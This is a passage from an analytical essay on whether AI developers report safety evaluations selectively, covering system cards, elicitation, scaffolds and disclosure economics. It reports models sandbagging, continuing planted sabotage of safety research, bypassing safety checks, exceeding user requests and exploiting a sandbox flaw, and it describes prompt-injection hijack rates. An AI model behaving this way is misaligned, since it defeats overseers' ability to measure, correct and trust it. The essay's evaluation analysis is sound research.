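| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Reporting only the chemistry scores would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, while reporting only the compliance rates would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and making a weapon requires much more than knowing chemistry.

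A developer that has both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores could publish whichever is more reassuring. It could report the pre-mitigation score for a weak model and the post-mitigation score for a capable model that usually refuses. The comparison does not show that any developer did this. If a developer switched from pre-mitigation to post-mitigation scores just as its models became more capable, that would be better evidence of selection than if it always reported the same kind.

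For some tests, Anthropic now reports results from both a helpful-only variant and the fully trained model. In June 2026 it released one underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In the card for the two models, Anthropic describes a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. A helpful-only variant met 67.1% of the criteria for success, while the fully trained model refused almost immediately. If Anthropic had published only the refusal, readers would not know how much of the campaign the model could run.

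The phrase "with safeguards" can mean several things. Anthropic tested how often instructions planted in web pages could hijack a model using a browser. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at the time | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
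| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was slightly harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, but with the safeguards then in use it was 13 times easier. No attack on it succeeded with the updated safeguards, which Anthropic was still only planning to deploy. Anthropic published all three results, but a developer that published only one could choose which of three quite different conclusions to present.

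A post-mitigation score may also partly reflect the behavior of another model. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request, they can pass it to Opus 4.8. This happened in more than half of the conversations in Anthropic's tests of attempted misuse. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than other recent Claude models, but this result is better evidence about the product than about the model inside it.

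### How hard the testers try

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model cannot do something, and the strength of that argument depends on how well the tests elicit the model's capabilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases in which better elicitation changed the result. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies.

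His clearest case concerns RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On some of these tasks, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. A reader of Anthropic's report would have concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was far less able at AI research than METR had shown Sonnet 3.6 to be.

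Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman complains that Anthropic did not explain why. He assumes that its elicitation was worse, though he allows that it may have had a good reason. The gap between the scores is good evidence that Anthropic underestimated the model, but weak evidence of selective reporting, because Anthropic mentioned METR's scores and so pointed readers to a less reassuring result.

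Meta's case is more extreme. Other researchers repeated some of its cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta correctly concluded that the model was not dangerous, but its tests could not support that conclusion. Poor testing alone would explain the gap, and Stein-Perlman does not suggest that Meta kept its set-up weak on purpose.

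The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time. If it gets ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A score based on one attempt is realistic if a failed attempt ends the task, and a score based on several attempts is realistic if a user can try repeatedly and recognise success. Google DeepMind first gave Gemini one attempt at AI research tasks and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72. The change made its model look more dangerous, so at least the second time, DeepMind was not choosing the more reassuring number.

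Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. By 2025 it was giving models a single attempt at AI research tasks. This produces lower, more reassuring scores, and Anthropic's original argument for ten attempts still applies. But Anthropic could have made the change to save time and money, and Stein-Perlman offers no evidence about its motive.

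Stein-Perlman calls his examples of bad elicitation cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large underestimates of capability occur, but not how often. The evidence of selection would be stronger if a developer elicited a skill well when advertising it and badly when testing whether it is dangerous.

A model can also cause poor elicitation. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only variant used in some of its biology tests for Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The variant was also an earlier version of the model. Anthropic calls it "representative" in one passage, but says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the variant's performance with the final model's.

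### What readers need in order to judge a score

A developer can name a test in a report but omit the score. In 2025 Anthropic called a group of three hacking exercises a key indicator of catastrophic risk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of them. Stein-Perlman found no score for its successor, Opus 4, only a statement that it had "achieved generally higher performance" on all three. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was not dangerous in this respect.

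A report can also omit a warning given in an earlier one. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger, because models had become too good at it. In its report on Claude 4, it used the test again and said the models were below the threshold, but did not mention its earlier doubts. Anthropic may have had a good reason to change its mind, but people who read only the later report would not have known that it had doubted the test.

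*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports more systematically. It checks each chemical or biological benchmark in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should include. Sixteen of the 23 items were each met fully or partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The table shows some of the items.

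| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error on a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' score on that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The reports met far fewer items for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one laboratory test and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long biological questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

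Google's results looked less alarming because it left out human scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

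OpenAI's report shows how the format of a question can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 virology questions with one correct answer each, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the group behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 clearly did better, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. But SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the easier format to avoid the harder one. OpenAI had also clearly explained a change of format in another test.

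The last omission in the table is probably the most useful to a selective developer, because a developer that has not said which results would count as dangerous can decide after seeing them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four tests it reported, and OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of the danger threshold. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for judging the evidence as a whole, but suggest that they could still publish a provisional list of warning signs.

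STREAM came out after the reports, so none of the companies was breaking a rule. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that others could score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. Stein-Perlman wrote the same year that companies were not getting better at running and interpreting the tests. Both could be right, since a developer can describe a weak test in detail.

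Outsiders who want to rerun a test also need to know exactly which version of the model the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses only general names such as "gpt-5-thinking", although OpenAI gives customers access to dated versions. If an outsider gets a worse score, OpenAI could reply that the outsider tested a different version, and nobody could check this from the card.

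### Set-up and scoring

Developers often test a model by sending it a question and scoring the answer. Many products, however, run the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, check its own work or divide a task among several copies of itself. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much scaffolds change safety scores by giving six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. He registered the main design in advance and analysed 60,112 answers to tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

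Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

The main reason seems to be that most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the questions up. Gringras therefore ran a separate experiment in which models answered the same questions with and without options. Without options, the safety score rose by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on bias, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by 9.2 points. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 with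 options to Opus 4.6 without them.

These differences do not mean that the models became safer or less safe. Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another AI model judged the open ones. A developer that knew about the gaps could still choose the format that gave the better score, report that score accurately and call the test by its usual name.

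Averages can also hide opposite effects. With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. Anthropic would look better by publishing the direct score, and Meta by publishing the scaffolded one. Gringras does not suggest that either company did so.

Scoring gives a developer even more freedom. Gringras re-scored refusals by searching for keywords instead of using an AI judge, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. He also ran 384 variations of the analysis. The scaffold with a critic slightly reduced safety in the main results but significantly improved safety in about 74% of the variations. An author who could pick one variation after seeing them all could conclude that the scaffold reduces safety or that it improves it.

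Mistakes can also look like findings. In a side experiment, a faulty text-matching rule produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the answers alongside the scores. A developer that does this only when a score looks bad will miss errors in its model's favor.

The study has limits as evidence about system cards. Its tests are not dangerous-capability evaluations, and Gringras built his own scaffolds instead of using commercial products. He also used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build the study's software, though the map-reduce result held when he excluded that model.

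Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 contains a small example of how scoring can reverse a result. In a test of planted instructions in coding work, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Adding safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from 8 to 11. Anthropic reported both figures and explained that the increase was well within what chance could produce.

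Results here also depend on the number of attempts. On a test of planted instructions run by Gray Swan, a single attack on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time, the same rate as for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5 and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported both the single-attempt and the 100-attempt rates. It had stopped reporting the part of the test in which the user is the attacker because the section now covered only attacks by third parties, so readers cannot tell how Mythos 5 would have done on that part.

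### Summaries and the pages behind them

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, so many readers will rely on its two-page summary. In July 2026 researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the card discloses that the model had become less safe in several respects, but gives this little prominence under a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

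The card's own text partly supports them:

| Subject | Summary | Body of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | Some regressions, largely dealt with in the Claude app | 54% appropriate responses without the app's instructions, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview |
| Planted instructions | Broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Worse than both in a browser, with the safeguards then in use |
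| Destructive actions | The model "does sometimes still" take them | More frequent than with Opus 4.8, and "an apparent regression" |
| Malicious coding requests | Not mentioned | Refused 90.3%, compared with 95.2% for Opus 4.8 |
| Sabotage of safety research | Not mentioned | Continued it in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8 |

Simula's complaint is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic admits the regression in the summary. With the app's standard instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time, better than Opus 4.8. But other companies that build products on the model do not get those instructions automatically, and the fix worked less well on one fault, agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope. If the card's margins of error are 95% intervals, the fall from 70% to 54% could also be due to chance.

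The complaint is stronger on planted instructions. In its summary, Anthropic cites the coding and computer-use tests, where Mythos 5 came between the two earlier models, to show that it was comparable to them. Anthropic also highlights Gray Swan's test, where Mythos 5 did best, but leaves out the browser test, where it did worst of the three, although all four tests measure the same kind of weakness. Anthropic may have regarded the problem as solved because its updated safeguards stopped every attack, but it had not yet deployed them. However, Simula's statement that the model is less effective at blocking these attacks is too simple. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 resisted them better than Opus 4.8 in all three of Anthropic's own tests when both models reasoned before acting.

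The word "still" suggests that destructive actions are an old problem that has not gone away, but the body of the card describes a problem that got worse. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to bypass safety checks and go beyond what the user had asked. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 complied "slightly more frequently" with malicious coding requests. The difference is five percentage points, but the model complied about twice as often. In the same test, it was the least likely of the models to refuse legitimate requests, so Anthropic may have seen the result as an acceptable trade-off.

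Simula reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions. Simula leaves out that the institute had placed the model in the middle of a task in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When the institute did not plant any sabotage, Mythos 5 never started it.

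The institute says the model may never encounter such a situation in real use, but calls the increase noteworthy because a model that has begun to misbehave might continue. Anthropic printed these conclusions in the institute's own words, 125 pages after the summary. Simula has no competing model to sell, so its omission of the condition shows that a summary can distort a result even when its writer has no commercial motive.

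Andon Labs, a testing company, also found that in a simulated business competition, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices and behaved worse than Opus 4.8 in some ways. Anthropic's summary omits these results but mentions METR's tests, which supported Anthropic's conclusion, and Gray Swan's. It also omits some favourable findings from the AI Security Institute, such as that Mythos 5 was less likely than earlier models to hold back when asked to help with safety research. The selection leans towards favourable results but is not completely one-sided.

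Anthropic also says in the summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, and that the company's judgement on novel weapons was much less clear than for previous models. It describes the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, so the summary is less reassuring on this point. This makes a general policy of hiding bad news unlikely. Still, because of the omissions, someone who read only the summary would probably think the model somewhat safer than someone who read the whole card.

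Anthropic's launch announcement, which is shorter still, describes the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It drops the comparison with Mythos Preview, which did slightly better. Most customers had never had access to Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 was the more relevant comparison for them.

Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This is probably the original version of a safeguard against using the model to develop competing AI systems. Anthropic changed it within two days of publishing the card and recorded the revision in the card's changelog. The Claude app now notifies users when the safeguard passes their request to another model.

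Three months later, Anthropic stated near the front of the Mythos 5.1 card that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw in a sandbox during an outside test. Anthropic therefore did not always keep such regressions out of the opening pages.

Simula says that comparable regressions appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and that Google's cards have similar limitations, but Simula's published summary gives no figures for either company. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that leaked into training data. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Critics can catch a developer leaving a bad result out of a summary only if the developer published it somewhere else, so a company that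 publishes less is harder to fault in this way.

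## Why developers would report selectively

When a developer omits a score or describes a result gently, there is seldom evidence of why. People who expect selective reporting therefore tend to argue from incentives. A developer controls its safety tests and decides which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check what it leaves out. Bad results can reduce its sales, damage its reputation, delay a launch or expose it to legal risk. Such a company will probably report selectively, even if nobody there sets out to deceive the public.

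### How well the premises hold

The best-supported premise is that developers control what is published, and their control can extend to tests by outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers 12 developers, none of which had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This does not mean that developers suppress reports. Anthropic, for example, printed the UK AI Security Institute's unflattering findings on Mythos 5 in the institute's own words.

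Bad results can cost a developer money in two ways. A result may stop a launch, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A developer that follows its own safety rules would have to stop the launch even if it kept the result secret, so it has a reason to choose easier tests or a more lenient threshold beforehand (test selection). Publishing a result may also put off customers, investors or regulators, which gives the developer a reason to leave it out (result selection).

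There is little direct evidence of how much publication hurts developers. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time on the day that Axios reported staff warnings about unreleased models. But the shares fell in premarket trading, possibly before the article appeared, and the fall may have had other causes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let evaluators work inside the company if the findings stay secret. That would make sense only if publication hurts developers, but it is a prediction, not a finding.

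Some worrying results, such as a high score on a hacking test, may increase sales. Bad results are therefore more likely to harm the developer when they show misbehaviour or weak safeguards than when they show dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders can check more than the argument allows. They can rerun public tests on public models, and employees can talk to journalists. Axios cited more than two dozen sources for its report on unreleased models. OpenAI also allows employees to request summaries of test results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so many people may know about a result that the public never sees. Hiding a result pays only if

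loss from publishing > loss from silence + chance of exposure × extra loss if exposed.

Suppose publishing a bad result would cost a developer $100 million in sales. Hiding it would cost $20 million, because some customers would become suspicious, and another $400 million if the result were exposed. Hiding it would then cost less on average if the chance of exposure were below 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and people inside may not either.

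Developers with similar incentives also make different promises. The same study scored how far each developer had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI at 64%, and Google DeepMind, which had not committed to publishing its results, at 43%. The scores measure promises rather than behaviour, and a company that competes on its reputation for safety may have more to gain from openness. But the differences suggest that commercial pressure leaves companies some choice.

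### What staff told interviewers

The interviews by Reuel and colleagues, from September and October 2025, are among the few sources in which people in the industry discuss these motives. One person, who worked on model design at a for-profit company in the United States, made the remarks about playing down bias and about testing mainly for adoption, business metrics or regulators. Another, who developed evaluations at a for-profit company in Canada, made the remark that companies stay silent on their environmental impact to avoid looking bad.

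A third company employee gave a different reason for testing, which was to let the company make an informed decision about how much risk to accept. A company with this motive wants accurate results for its own use, so it might test thoroughly and still report selectively.

Concern for reputation can also lead to more testing. A university researcher told the interviewers that companies worry about reputational harm and so focus more on toxic output, a risk that corporate managers understand, than on bias. This fits the argument from incentives quite well, because anyone can provoke an offensive answer from a chatbot and post it online, so a company gains little by hiding the problem. By contrast, outsiders cannot measure the energy a company used in training. But an interviewee at a startup pointed out that offensive content is also easier to define and measure than most other social impacts,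 which could explain the pattern without any concern for reputation.

Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies. Two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. The researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals, and did not name them or their employers. Interviewers were to show participants charts of the trends before asking why reporting had changed, and the charts may have encouraged participants to look for a discreditable explanation. Reuel and colleagues say the interviews are not meant to be representative.

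The conversations were also about social impacts such as bias and energy use, not about weapons or cyberattacks. The interview guide included a question about evaluations that an organisation had run but not reported, but interviewers could skip that part. None of the remarks above is about a particular result that a company withheld. The remarks are good evidence that some staff recognise the incentive, but they cannot show how often companies act on it or whether companies treat dangerous-capability evaluations the same way.

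### Why silence might give a developer away

An argument from economics implies that developers would not report selectively. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. The seller may stay silent about the number in a box but may not lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague or silent.

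The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose three firms run the same safeguard test, on which a higher score is better. Firm A scores 90, firm B 50 and firm C 40. Customers know the three scores but not which firm got which, and they prefer the firm they think is safest.

If all three firms stay silent, readers expect each of them to have the average score of 60. Firm A can do better by publishing its 90. Readers then know that the silent firms scored 50 and 40, so they expect 45 from each. Firm B now does better by publishing its 50. Readers can then work out that firm C scored 40, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

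Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, which models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something, they assume the worst, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the seller controls what to publish, loses sales from bad news and knows things that buyers cannot see, yet does not report selectively. The three premises of the argument from incentives are therefore not enough to establish that developers would report selectively. The argument also requires readers to be less suspicious of silence than the buyers in these models.

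### Why silence often works anyway

Readers of a system card often do not know whether the developer ran a test, so a developer can hide a bad result by not reporting it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that if some managers have no information to disclose, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Milgrom had noted that his result assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

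Now suppose there are six firms, two each of quality 90, 50 and 40, and only one firm in each pair has run the test. The firm that scored 90 publishes. The three untested firms have no results to publish and cannot prove that they have none. If the firms that scored 50 and 40 also stay silent, the five silent firms have qualities of 90, 50, 50, 40 and 40. Readers who understand this will estimate each silent firm's quality at the average, 54. Publishing a score of 50 or 40 would lower readers' estimate of the firm, so both firms stay silent.

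The result depends on how many firms readers believe have run the test:

| Share of firms that ran the test | What readers expect from a silent firm | Scores that firms publish |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 90 and 50 |
| 90% | 45 | 90 and 50 |
| 50% | 54 | 90 only |
| 10% | 59 | 90 only |

In this example, a firm that scored 50 hides its result whenever fewer than 75% of firms have run the test. Readers suspect silent firms and mark them down from 60, but they cannot tell which ones are hiding a result, so they also mark down firms that never ran the test. In the second-last case, an untested firm of average quality loses six points.

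Outsiders face this uncertainty with real developers. For example, they don't know whether DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba ran cybersecurity tests. There was less uncertainty about Grok 4, because an adviser to xAI said publicly that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. By Dye's reasoning, people who believed the adviser should have become more suspicious of xAI's silence.

A company's response to bad news can also be revealing. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers managers who disclose information only after investors have learned bad news elsewhere, to show that matters are not as bad as investors feared. Those managers had evidently been withholding the information. Similarly, if a developer answers an outsider's alarming score with a milder one from its own earlier tests, readers learn that it had an unpublished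 result. The date of the test matters, however, because the developer may have run it in response to the outsider's score.

Even readers who know about every test may not have time to read every result. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in fewer facts than the salesman has. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, and so is not misled by the selection. If a launch announcement gives safeguard scores of 99, 95 and 92, for example, this buyer would assume that any comparable scores left out are 92 or lower.

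*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

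Firms can gain by hiding bad scores if some readers are trusting, even if everyone could know that all the firms had run the test. In the original three-firm example, suppose that 60% of readers overlook a missing score and assume the average of 60. The other 40% realise that the silent firms scored 50 and 40, and expect 45. Silent firms then get an average rating of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45 = 54, so the firm that scored 50 again does better by withholding its score.

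Readers also can't easily verify safety scores. Grossman limited this part of his analysis to claims that anyone can check at no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box, but a safeguard score depends on how hard the testers tried to break the safeguard. If readers penalize developers for publishing nothing but can't judge the quality of a test, developers may respond by publishing high scores from easy tests.

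A greater risk of exposure does not always lead to more disclosure, either. In a later model, presented in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that a seller who must compensate buyers for withholding information may disclose less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rise. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. The model may not apply well to AI, because most people who rely on a system card could not expect compensation from its publisher.

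### Innocent causes

Developers release models to tight deadlines, and writing up a test takes time. Reuel and colleagues found that reports developers published after release tended to be more detailed than those published at launch. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, appeared about a year and a half after the model. Staff may have had too little time before launch, but a company might also wait until a bad result can no longer affect sales. The researchers call this finding preliminary because only 13% of the developers' evaluations in their data came after release.

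Staff shortages, a lack of good tests and missing information from suppliers can also explain gaps. One interviewee at a for-profit company described designing new evaluation methods as "incredibly time consuming". A non-profit wanted to report its environmental impact, but some of the providers it rented computing power from would not disclose the location of their data centres, which affects how much power the work uses.

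Security can justify withholding some details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a paper on testing whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, recommends publishing overall results while giving the detailed evidence to the affected organisations and authorised reviewers. A developer that also withholds the overall results needs another reason.

Lawyers may also advise a company to say less. Reuel and colleagues suggest that most developers have not adopted some of the proposed formats for documenting AI systems because they worry about revealing possibly unlawful use of training data. A lawyer reviewing a system card has similar reasons to be cautious, since an admission that a model is unsafe could help someone who later sues. This advice can be proper, but it affects the reporting of bad results much more than good ones.

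Tight deadlines and small teams can skew the public record if managers decide which results to write up first, or if bad results take longer because staff recheck them and lawyers reword them. If staff simply run out of time and leave out results regardless of what those results show, they should omit good and bad ones in proportion, which would not make the record look better.

### When developers publish bad results

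Developers sometimes disclose results that might hurt them. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability, and Anthropic disclosed how seldom Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests without its production safeguards. OpenAI could probably have left out the Astra result with little risk of exposure, because few outsiders could have measured the model's monitorability. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument from incentives, in which developers hide whatever might hurt them.

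Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI gave up a launch because of a safety problem, which is stronger evidence of good faith than a paragraph in a long card. But the Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so OpenAI may have spoken partly because the news was already coming out. The remarks CBS News quotes include no test scores, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short.

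Some warnings of danger may also advertise a model's power. A high score on a hacking test plausibly does, and the same may be slightly true of the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra, since Jain added that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones. But OpenAI could not sell a model it was withholding, and few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. Astra's monitorability and the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5 are even less plausible as advertising, because neither makes the model more useful to an ordinary customer and both give a business a reason to hesitate.

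A developer may also benefit from admitting a few faults because the admissions make its other claims more believable. The best evidence against selective reporting is therefore an admission that harms the developer and that concerns a result outsiders would probably not have found. Outsiders seem unlikely to have found Astra's reduced monitorability, but it is not known whether OpenAI lost any customers by admitting it.

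Developers could fairly complain that openness attracts criticism. Simula, for example, criticized Anthropic's detailed card for Mythos 5. If this is typical, developers who publish more get more bad press, which gives them another reason to stay silent.

Developers also face criticism when they disclose too little. xAI drew public criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and the Future of Life Institute graded it well below Anthropic for sharing information. These examples are too few to show whether such criticism does more damage than criticism of what a developer discloses. Anthropic's openness does not excuse a misleading summary, so critics were right to point it out. But they could reduce the penalty for openness by asking every rival for the same figures and naming those that refuse.

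## Reporting standards and registering tests in advance

Critics who want every developer to report the same figures must first agree on which figures. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have proposed several lists. Most specify what a developer should report about a test it has already run and decided to publish. Preregistration instead involves publishing a dated plan before testing that states which tests the developer will run and how it will score and report them. Readers can then notice when a promised result is missing.

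### What developers would have to write down

The most detailed list is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each test, a developer would report:

- the danger that the test bears on, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and a sample question
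- the number of questions, how the grading rules came about, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the elicitation
- typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- how people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison

The developer would also report its overall conclusion, what results would have changed it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

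A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, a developer gets half a point for saying whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To get the full point, it must also say which scores would be strong evidence, explain why and say whether it chose that range before or after running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, a developer has registered with an outside body that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would rule out expert-level skill, because novices with some scientific training score 60% and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked stated such conditions for its overall conclusions.

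Audit cards, the format proposed by Staufer and colleagues, deal more with the circumstances of a test. Evaluators would state who they are, what they tested and how, what access, time and computing power they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. A low hacking score is less reassuring if readers learn that the testers had only two days and a version of the model that often refused requests. The 20 reports the team scored averaged 0.86 out of 2. Scores varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

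Two proposals have similar names. EvalCards is a format for describing evaluations, and according to a comparison in *Evaluation Cards*, it covers only part of what a full report needs. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is mainly a database. Its software collects published results, records who reported each score, and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, and scores that are hard to compare.

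The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so readers seldom have a second score to compare with the developer's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

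The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would first define what they want to find out and then choose benchmarks that fit that purpose. The draft focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to tests of behaviour. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to widen the scope in the final version.

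NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice announcing the draft of NIST AI 800-2, describes adoption as voluntary and invites comments until 31 March. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 in its own best-practice document, which does not cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results. At the end of August, the creator of PRML, a project for fixing test criteria in advance, still cited the NIST guidance as a draft. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the project's funding page, says the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, though the creator has an interest in that comparison.

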